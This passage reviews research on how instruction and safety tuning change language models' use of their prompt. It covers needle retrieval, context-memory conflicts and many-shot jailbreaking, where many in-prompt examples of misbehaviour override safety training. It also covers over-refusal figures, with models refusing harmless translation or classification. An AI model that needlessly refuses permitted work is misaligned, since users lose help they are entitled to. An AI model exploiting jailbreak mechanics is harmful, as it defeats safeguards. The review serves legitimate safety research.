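Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, used a version of Wu and colleagues' needle test, in which a model has to find a sentence hidden in unrelated text. They compared eight open base models with their developers' instruction-tuned versions, using 400 combinations of text length and position. They also wrote the opening words of the reply, so that a base model could complete the answer without having to follow an instruction. The score was

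recall = keywords of the answer that appear in the reply / all keywords of the answer

Chat models normally receive their prompt inside a chat template, a set of markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. With the template, six of the eight tuned models had lower recall than their base models, and the largest drop was from 100 to 84.7 percent. Without the template, recall rose in all eight tuned models, though only slightly in some, and the model with the largest drop recovered to 99.3 percent.

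A tuned model has the same weights with and without the template, so a lost ability can't explain the lower recall. The template changes the heads' input, and the model then uses the text less. In the terms used for the insulting letter, this changes how the model uses the heads rather than what they can do. But the heads may still differ from those in the base model in ways the test might miss. Most scores were close to 100 percent, where a somewhat weaker head could still find the sentence, and a reply can contain every keyword without being an exact copy.

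Leaving out the opening words further reduced recall in the weakest model, from 84.7 to 72.0 percent. We would expect this if the model relied on induction heads to copy the answer.

To see what the template changes, Wang and colleagues examined one head in a middle layer of each model. They chose the head that attended most to the user's text without the template. With the template, its attention shifted from the user's text to the assistant's part of the prompt in every model. Choosing the head this way probably exaggerates the shift, as it did with the opinion heads.

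They then shifted attention back towards the user's text by multiplying the attention to all other tokens by a factor α below 1 and rescaling the total to 1. If a head gives the user's text 60 percent of its attention, an α of 0.5 raises this to 75 percent (0.6 / 0.8). Adjusting one head per layer raised recall in Llama-2-13B-Chat from 92.1 to 93.8 percent, compared with 95.8 percent without the template. The shift in attention therefore seems to explain some of the loss, but less than half of it in this model. The adjustment also slightly lowered scores on a reading test that requires arithmetic.

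The proposed remedy is based on the idea that training examples a model can answer without the user's text teach it to neglect that text. Wang and colleagues scored each example by how much a small tuned model attended to the user's text while processing the reply. Only 10 to 23 percent of the instructions in three common datasets passed their threshold. The team added a special indicator token to these instructions during training and to every prompt in the tests.

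| Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on | Recall after ordinary training | Recall with the indicator |
|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 33.8% | 70.1% |
| WizardLM-70K (tested on shorter texts) | 73.8% | 92.5% |
| UltraChat-200K | 98.5% | 97.3% |

The middle column is the most relevant to copying. The same base model recalled a third of the keywords after training on one dataset and nearly all of them after training on another. The researchers had removed refusals from ShareGPT and WizardLM-70K before training, so refusal training can't have caused the low recall in models trained on them. A chat model's overlooking or misquoting its prompt is therefore not evidence that safety training damaged its copying heads.

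The indicator token helped in two of the three cases, but on ShareGPT it also lowered Llama-2-7B's rating for general conversation from 6.5 to 5.7. The researchers always used the token when testing the models trained with it, so we can't tell whether the token itself makes a model use the text more or whether the new training had this effect on all prompts.

### When the prompt contradicts a memorised fact

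A model may also find the relevant passage and still answer from what it learned in pretraining. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) gave models passages that contradict well-known facts, such as a fictional history in which Lyon is the capital of France. They also asked for a phrase that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy" instead of the familiar "fonder". They repeated the tests throughout instruction tuning and counted how often the model followed the prompt.

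Llama-2-7B's accuracy on questions about fictional world events rose from 40 to almost 90 percent early in tuning, then gradually declined. Its accuracy on the altered quotations rose from 40 to 70 percent before falling. Accuracy rose and fell in the same way across three model families and three training datasets, often peaking well before the end of the first pass through the data. Scores on standard benchmarks kept improving, even on a reading comprehension test. The passages in that test usually agree with the facts, so a model can do well while relying on them less.

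The researchers tested several explanations for the decline by changing the training data. Removing examples that mentioned countries or capitals didn't prevent the decline on questions about capitals, so the models hadn't just memorised those facts more firmly. Keeping only examples that came with a context didn't prevent it either. A decline occurred even after training on a dataset in which every passage contains the answer word for word. But when the researchers removed the quarter of examples whose answers the model could predict best without the context, the decline almost disappeared.

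The proposed explanation is that different examples have the most influence at different stages of training. Each example raises the correct token's logit in proportion to 1 minus that token's probability. Suppose that early on, the correct token has a probability of 10 percent when only the context supplies the answer, and 60 percent when the model also knows it from pretraining. The increases are then proportional to 0.9 and 0.4, so training mainly teaches the model to use the context. Later the probabilities might be 98 and 85 percent, which makes the increases proportional to 0.02 and 0.15. The examples with familiar answers now have more influence, and the model can reduce its remaining error on them by relying more on memory.

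Goyal and colleagues analysed this process mathematically in a one-layer transformer with a single attention head. They kept the value matrix fixed and let training change only the matrix that determines where the head attends, so the decline in context reliance in this small model comes from a change in the head's QK circuit, which changes what the head does. A large network has many other components that could change instead. In Llama-2-7B, average attention to the context rose and then fell during tuning, but the researchers draw no causal conclusion from this.

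More recent models also have this problem. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* is one of several attempts to correct it. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) reports that accuracy in Qwen3-8B fell from 71 to 56 percent when the context conflicted with what the model had memorised. Its remedy adds a penalty for low attention to the conflicting text:

loss = (1 − λ) · ordinary prediction loss + λ · average of (1 − attention to the conflicting text)

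On one set of questions with several such conflicts, the share of exact answers rose from 50.2 to 89.7 percent. The method also filters out irrelevant text and marks the conflicting statements, so the penalty probably accounts for only part of the gain.

Memory should interfere less when a model copies a private letter, such as the one insulting Martin, because no model has memorised it and the context is the only source. A misquoted proverb is a harder test of exact copying, because a tuned model might silently correct it. That correction would look like a failure of the copying heads, even if they had promoted the misquoted word and other components had outweighed them.

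### Training with more or less context

In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of each of three base models, one on examples with relevant documents and one on examples without them. They then asked the models questions accompanied by documents that contradict well-known facts.

| Base model | Accuracy after training without documents | Accuracy after training with documents |
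|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54.1% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.7% | 72.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.2% | 71.0% |

The models trained with documents did worse when they had to answer from memory. The researchers also varied the share of training examples that included documents from 0 to 100 percent. A larger share generally improved answers when documents were available and slightly worsened them when they weren't.

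Training with documents also changed the model's attention. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained with documents attended most to them for 60.6 percent of the tokens it generated. For a version trained without them, this fell to 23.6 percent, and the model attended most often to its own earlier words. The training documents were placed in the reply, next to the sentences they supported, rather than in the user's turn, so the effect may differ when a user pastes in a text.

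Lee and colleagues also used the tuned models as the language component of systems that describe pictures. The systems built on models trained with documents generally made up fewer details. An image contains no earlier text token for an induction head to match, so the training seems to have changed something broader than token-by-token copying.

Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, tested the effect of a context's relevance separately from that of its length. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on questions about health, economics, law and psychology. Every question came with eight documents, of which none, four or all eight were from the question's field. Models trained with more relevant documents did better when documents supported the correct answer, but they did worse without documents, and documents that supported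 a wrong answer misled them more often.

These results differ from the decline that Goyal and colleagues found in training on passages. Both fit the view that training increases reliance on a context when the context makes the answer easier to predict than memory does, and can reduce that reliance once the model predicts the answer well without the context. Training a model to rely on its context can also weaken its other abilities. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) found that fine-tuning Vicuna-7B on context-dependent tasks made its answers more faithful to the context but lowered its instruction-following scores by 37.9 percent.

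In their most useful experiment for the copying hypothesis, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained either only the attention weights or only the MLP layers of three smaller models, with eight relevant documents per question. Training only the attention weights improved answers when the documents were supporting but led to more errors when they were misleading. Training only the MLP layers improved answers without documents. Changes to attention weights can therefore make a model rely more on its context, so we can't assume that the attention heads stay the same whenever reliance changes.

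The experiment doesn't identify which heads changed, so the important changes could be in the copying heads or in earlier heads that determine their input. Uzunoglu and colleagues also found that fully fine-tuned models gave more attention to the documents, mostly in the middle layers, but they didn't measure copying of random tokens. Scoring the induction heads in these models before and after training would show whether reliance on context can change while exact copying stays constant.

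### A power law for patterns in the prompt

A prompt can also contain examples of a pattern, such as English words followed by their French translations. The more examples there are, the more likely the model is to continue the pattern. Researchers often measure this with the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is lower when the model gives the continuation a higher probability. For n examples, a power law has the form

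NLL(n) = C · n^(−α) + F

where F is a floor that the NLL approaches as n grows. If F is zero, taking logarithms gives a straight line:

log NLL(n) = log C − α · log n

The intercept, log C, describes how unlikely the continuation is after a single example. The exponent α, the steepness of the line, describes how quickly further examples help. Training could change either one. The probabilities below use invented values and treat the continuation as a single token.

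| Examples in the prompt | Before training (C = 4, α = 0.5) | Higher intercept (C = 8, α = 0.5) | Smaller exponent (C = 4, α = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 0.03% | 1.8% |
| 16 | 37% | 14% | 5% |
| 64 | 61% | 37% | 7% |
| 256 | 78% | 61% | 10% |

Raising the intercept C has a large effect at first, but more examples can make up for it. If C doubles, the model needs 2^(1/α) times as many examples to reach the same probability, which is four times as many here. Reducing the exponent α makes no difference after one example, but it makes all the later ones less effective.

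The distinction matters for safety because a prompt with many examples of an assistant misbehaving can override a model's safety training. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) summarises earlier work by Anil and colleagues, which found that ordinary fine-tuning raised the intercept for such behaviour but left the slope unchanged. The trained models were less likely to misbehave at first, but each further example had as much effect as before.

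Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, describe the same kind of curve in terms of competing tasks. The model starts with a prior probability ρ for each task and updates it as examples arrive. With two tasks, their formula implies

odds of task A after n examples = (ρ(A) / ρ(B)) · (P(A) / P(B))^(Kn)

P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities of an example under tasks A and B, and K measures how much the model learns from each example. Suppose K is 1, each example is twice as likely under task A as under task B, and the initial odds are 100 to 1 against task A. Task A becomes more likely than task B after seven examples. If training changes the initial odds to 10,000 to 1 against task A, this takes 14 examples. If training instead made the examples equally likely under both tasks, no number of them would be enough.

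When Arora and colleagues fitted their law to Llama 3.1 8B, the chat version had a lower prior for unsafe behaviour than the base version, but with enough examples both versions assigned nearly all their probability to the unsafe task. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning changed the model's initial likelihood of adopting the behaviour, not its ability to learn the behaviour from the prompt.

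This conclusion depends on the law describing the model well, and other curves fit the data about equally well. In small models trained on artificial data, small amounts of supervised fine-tuning mainly changed the prior, while DPO also changed the probabilities within each task, even for the task it was meant to favour. Preference training may therefore affect more than a model's prior.

### Training that flattens the curve

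Ackerman and Panickssery tried to stop a model from following such harmful patterns, however long they became, without making it worse at learning harmless ones. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples. Some contained a long pattern of bad behaviour followed by an appropriate reply, and others were ordinary conversations or number sequences to continue.

When the examples showed the assistant insulting the user, the slope changed from −0.013 to about zero after the training, so further examples no longer made an insult more likely. After 48 examples, two other models judged 3 to 4 percent of the original model's replies appropriate, compared with 97 to 100 percent after the training. On three sets of harmful questions, the share of replies judged appropriate rose from 54–79 percent to 96–99 percent, though the curve didn't become completely flat on all of them.

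The model still learned harmless patterns. In one test, it was as good as before at working out from examples alone that it should label digits as even or odd. It also refused fewer harmless requests. The researchers attribute the difference from the earlier result to the greater variety of formats in their training examples. They tested only one model, with a fairly short context window, so the curve might start to fall again with much longer prompts.

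Training can evidently make a model ignore one kind of pattern while still using others. General damage to in-context learning would probably have shown up in the digit test. But the researchers didn't look at attention heads, so the training could have changed heads that respond selectively to harmful content, the input to those heads, or a later component that outweighs them. They also didn't test whether the model would still copy an insulting letter after learning not to insult the user.

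### Why following a pattern isn't the same as copying

Pattern-following and verbatim copying both require a model to use earlier text to predict what comes next. Raising the intercept without changing the slope also resembles the case where refusal training makes "Sorry" more likely than "Dear" but does not change the copying heads. The results on patterns are therefore reasonable evidence that training can make a model less ready to do something without making its context less effective.

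Results from prompts that contain example questions and answers are weaker evidence about the copying heads, because the answer to the new question isn't in the prompt. The examples show what kind of answer to give, but the model has to supply the content. In larger models, following such examples depends more on function-vector heads than on induction heads, so safety training could change how a model follows patterns without affecting the induction heads, or the reverse.

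The number of examples also has no direct counterpart in copying, because one copy of the insulting letter in the prompt already contains every word the model needs. As the model copies the letter, the part already in the reply grows, which gives the induction heads more text to match. The studies of harmful patterns usually average the negative log-likelihood (NLL) over a whole reply, so they can't separate a change in its first token from a change in the hundredth.

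A closer equivalent would be to plot the NLL of the next token against the number of tokens already copied, before and after refusal training, for the insulting letter, a harmless letter and a random string. If only the first few tokens of the insulting letter became less likely, the training would have affected how copying starts. If the random string also became harder to copy throughout, a change to the copying circuit itself would be the more likely cause.

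## What models do when asked to reproduce objectionable text

A chat model that copies an insulting letter may be doing what its developer intended. Translators, court clerks and content moderators handle text they wouldn't write themselves, and a model that refuses to reproduce it is of little use to them. We can treat a copy as evidence about safety training only if we know whether the training was meant to prevent it.

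### What developers intend

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, divides disallowed content into three tiers. Prohibited content, which consists only of sexual content involving minors, is forbidden even when the user supplies the text. Restricted content includes detailed instructions for causing harm and private information about people. Sensitive content, such as gore and hateful language, is acceptable in some contexts, for instance teaching history.

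The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec has a separate rule for restricted or sensitive text that the user pastes in. If asked, the model should translate, paraphrase, summarise, classify, encode or format the text, or correct its grammar, even if it would normally have to withhold the result. OpenAI argues that a user who already has the text gains little from a transformed version, and that many other tools can do the same.

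The rule limits the model to what is in the user's text, so the model shouldn't fill in missing parts, fix errors in instructions for doing something harmful, or look up a text from its title or a link. It also shouldn't carry out a prohibited action just because the user calls it a translation. OpenAI gives two mild examples. One user wants to know how to ask in German where to buy cannabis, and another wants the names, class years and phone numbers from an alumni directory put in a spreadsheet. OpenAI counts refusing either request as a violation.

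The list of tasks doesn't include exact copying, but it only gives examples, and copying adds even less to a text than translating does. The letter to Martin should be an easy case because OpenAI's rule against abuse doesn't apply when a user explicitly asks for abuse and the request breaks no other rule. If the letter attacked Martin for his religion, the model would need the exception for user-supplied text. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, already lists that exception.

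Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, generally prefers judgment to fixed rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) reserves firm rules mainly for situations where mistakes would have severe consequences or where people could exploit a model's flexibility. It also rejects a "refuse-if-in-doubt" approach to helping. Under this approach, whether to copy the letter would presumably depend on circumstances such as whether the user wants to send it or show it to the police. Askell and colleagues prefer judgment partly because, they write, teaching Claude even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects on how the model understands itself. If so, training a model never to copy insults could make it reluctant to copy other texts.

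Models don't always follow their developers' rules. OpenAI's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports that GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec on 72 percent of test prompts and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87 percent. The test has 596 prompts for 225 clauses, fewer than three per clause, and the results don't include a separate figure for user-supplied text. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) had companies' models judge their own answers against the companies' rules, and the average scores were 82 percent for Anthropic, 76 percent for OpenAI and 64 percent for Google. The researchers deliberately included prompts that tend to produce bad answers, so these percentages don't describe ordinary use, but they are reason enough not to infer a model's behavior from its developer's published rules.

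### From translation to new writing

*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of what models do with harmful text. The researchers collected 1,357 harmful texts written by a model without safety training and combined each with nine ordinary tasks. Some tasks, such as translation, depend almost entirely on the supplied text. Others require new content, such as posts on the same topic about an invented ethnic group. OpenAI's automatic moderation tool then labelled each reply from nine chat models as harmful or harmless.

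| Task | Replies labelled harmful, average of nine models | Replies labelled harmful, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Translate the text | 51.2% | 95.6% |
| Summarise it | 40.0% | 74.0% |
| Polish it | 31.9% | 41.6% |
| Extend it | 26.8% | 43.3% |
| Write something new in its style | 9.5% | 2.1% |
| Write new posts on its topic | 7.1% | 0.4% |

Qwen3 translated nearly everything but almost never wrote harmful posts of its own. However, the study measured harmful output, not refusals. A faithful translation of a harmful text counts as harmful, but a model asked for a post can write a harmless one on the same topic without refusing. The gap between the top and bottom rows therefore overstates the difference in refusals by an unknown amount.

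A smaller experiment in the same study makes a fairer comparison. The models had to write posts about a fictional character, using either a supplied hateful text alone or that text and their own knowledge. People rather than software judged the posts. GPT-4 Turbo's share of harmful posts was 31.9 percentage points higher when it could use only the supplied text. For three other models the difference was between 8.5 and 23.4 points, and Llama 2 and Llama 3 wrote no harmful posts in either condition. Chu and colleagues infer that models filter their own knowledge more strictly than a user's text. However, they didn't look inside the models, and the difference might instead arise because a model restricted to a hateful text has little harmless material to use.

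Whether models give a harmful reply depends on the subject of the text as well as the task. On average, a text with graphic violence led to harmful replies on 4.8 of the nine tasks, and a hateful text on only 0.9.

Chu and colleagues regard these replies as a failure of safety training. They cite a professional code that requires human translators to refuse material that could harm the public, such as instructions for making weapons. OpenAI's rule on translation is nearly the opposite. By Chu and colleagues' standard, GPT-5.2 is less safe than the older GPT-4 Turbo, because 35.5 percent of its replies were harmful, compared with 21.7 percent. Some of that increase may come from GPT-5.2 following OpenAI's rule.

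The researchers also asked six of the models to translate 94 hateful texts, with or without an instruction to check first whether the text was safe. With the instruction, the share of harmful translations was below 5 percent in five models and fell from 100 to 27.7 percent in GPT-3.5 Turbo. The weights were the same in both conditions, so these models can recognise a hateful text and decline to translate it, but often don't unless the prompt tells them to check.

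### Refusals of harmless tasks

Some models wrongly refuse to process a text when doing so would be harmless. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, studied this mainly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with tasks such as judging whether the sentence "How to kill a person?" is positive or negative. The model refused 36.7 percent of harmless requests to translate a text, 27.7 percent of those to classify its sentiment and 24.0 percent of those to list its keywords. But it refused only 1.6 percent of requests to label each word's part of speech and one of 186 requests to put the words in random order.

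The shuffling result is the most useful for understanding copying, because a model has to output every word of a sentence to shuffle it, whereas a list of keywords contains only a few. If models refused in order to avoid producing objectionable words, shuffling should have caused more refusals than listing keywords. The refusals seem to depend more on how the request describes the task. Part of the difference could come from the texts, since the number of prompts varied by task, from 47 for sentiment to 645 for keywords. The study did not include exact copying, and no published study appears to have compared refusals of exact copying with refusals to write a similar text.

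Llama-3.1-8B refused translation more often than any other task, but the nine models in the other study produced harmful text most often when translating. The choice of models probably explains much of this difference. An earlier Llama 3 model was the most cautious of the nine, giving harmful replies in only 4.3 percent of cases across all tasks.

Additional safety training can make a model refuse many more harmless requests. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) compared a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with two versions that had received further safety training. The original refused 1.6 percent of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, while the other two refused 41.2 and 36.4 percent. The models were asked to answer these questions, not to copy text.

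### Refusals that begin late

Qi and colleagues found that refusal training acts mostly on the first few tokens of a reply, but a model can also refuse after it has started to answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces one such refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. The model recognised the harmful subject only after writing it out, and its tendency to finish a grammatical sentence then delayed the refusal further.

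A pasted letter is different because its insults appear in plain text in the prompt. Still, the delay described in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* suggests that other influences on the output can temporarily override a refusal. Copying heads could be one such influence.

### Three explanations for the same copy

Suppose a model refuses to write an insulting letter to Martin but copies one that the user has pasted in. One explanation is that the developer trained the model to comply with requests to reproduce a user's text. OpenAI's rule makes this plausible for its recent models, but GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is much older than the rule, had the highest share of harmful replies of the nine models.

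The refusal data may also lack copying tasks. If every refusal example is a direct request for something harmful, the model may never learn to decline a request like "copy this letter." Chu and colleagues looked through 500 examples from hh-rlhf, a large public dataset for preference training, and found none that resembled a translation task. With a sample that size, such tasks could still make up as much as about 0.6 percent of the dataset, which might be enough to matter. The datasets behind most commercial models aren't public, so outsiders can't check them for the same gap.

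Or the refusal signal may be present without affecting the copying heads. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that when the user asks for a new insulting letter, "Dear" has a logit of 4 and refusal training has raised "Sorry" from 2 to 6, so the model refuses. When the user asks for a copy instead, the copying head raises "Dear" to 7. The refusal signal still puts "Sorry" at 6, but "Dear" is now higher, so the model copies the letter.

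If policy or a gap in the data were the reason, the logit for "Sorry" would stay at 2 during the copying request. "Dear" is the most probable token in all three cases, so we can't distinguish them from a single reply. Many replies to the same prompt would provide some evidence, because the model would apologise 27 percent of the time with "Sorry" at 6 and less than 1 percent of the time with "Sorry" at 2. But a model with "Dear" at 3 and "Sorry" at 2 would also apologise 27 percent of the time, so we can't determine from the output whether the competing refusal and copying signals are both strong or both weak.

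The effect of asking for a safety check is just as ambiguous. The instruction could override a policy of compliance, or make a copying request resemble the requests in the refusal data. It could also strengthen an existing refusal signal enough to outweigh the copying heads.

### Measuring the refusal signal during copying

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to measure the refusal signal and the copying heads at the same time. *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings* (Goel, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) does something close to this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model correctly answered all 129 questions, each with two possible answers. When the user stated a harmful purpose before asking, accuracy fell to 48.1 percent, about chance.

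An internal feature that marks correct answers was still more active on the right answer in about 93 percent of cases, so the model hadn't lost track of the facts, and a late component wasn't reversing the choice. Instead, the attention heads that normally fetch the right answer from the prompt no longer attended to it reliably. The cause was a feature that is also active when the model declines a request and offers an alternative. In the heads' QK circuits, this feature lowered attention to text that the model had marked as harmful. Weakening the feature raised accuracy to 93 percent, and weakening it only in the query inputs of some middle-layer heads worked equally well.

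So a refusal signal can reach heads that retrieve something from the prompt. This looks like the case in the insulting letter example where earlier layers give a head a different input, although Goel and colleagues don't know whether post-training also changed the heads. The base model answered every question correctly despite the harmful purpose, so the effect appeared during post-training. These results are preliminary and come from one model. They may not extend to heads that copy a whole page, and the same is true of the results on answer retrieval heads in Llama.

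The same method would work for the letter. Once the model's reply contains half of it, a researcher could raise the refusal signal to the level it reaches when the user asks for a new insulting letter, then check whether the token induction heads still promote the letter's next word.

Maskey and colleagues found that in Llama-3.1-8B, the direction separating harmless requests the model refused from those it answered varied with the task. Removing the general refusal direction reduced needless refusals from 55 to 25 percent, while a method adapted to each task eliminated them. The directions varied much less in the two other models they tested. Measuring only the general direction could miss a refusal signal specific to copying, so it would be safer to compute one from copying requests that the model refused and others that it fulfilled.

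Testing one head at a time probably won't be enough. When Maskey and colleagues replaced the output of a single head at the last token of the prompt, even the most influential heads reversed only 3 of 49 needless refusals.

| Why the model copies the letter | Refusal signal during copying | After raising the signal to its level for a new letter | After retraining without examples of permitted copying |
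|---|---|---|---|
| Policy permits it | Weak | Refuses | Refuses |
| The refusal data didn't cover it | Weak | Refuses | Copies |
| The signal doesn't affect the copying heads | Strong | Copies, because the signal was already that strong | Copies |

The internal measurements single out the last explanation but can't distinguish the other two, since both predict a weak signal. Distinguishing those two requires changing the training data and retraining the model. Olmo 3 would be suitable because its training data is public. The last column assumes that refusals would spread to copying if no examples taught the model otherwise, which seems likely given how far they spread in the reasoning model.
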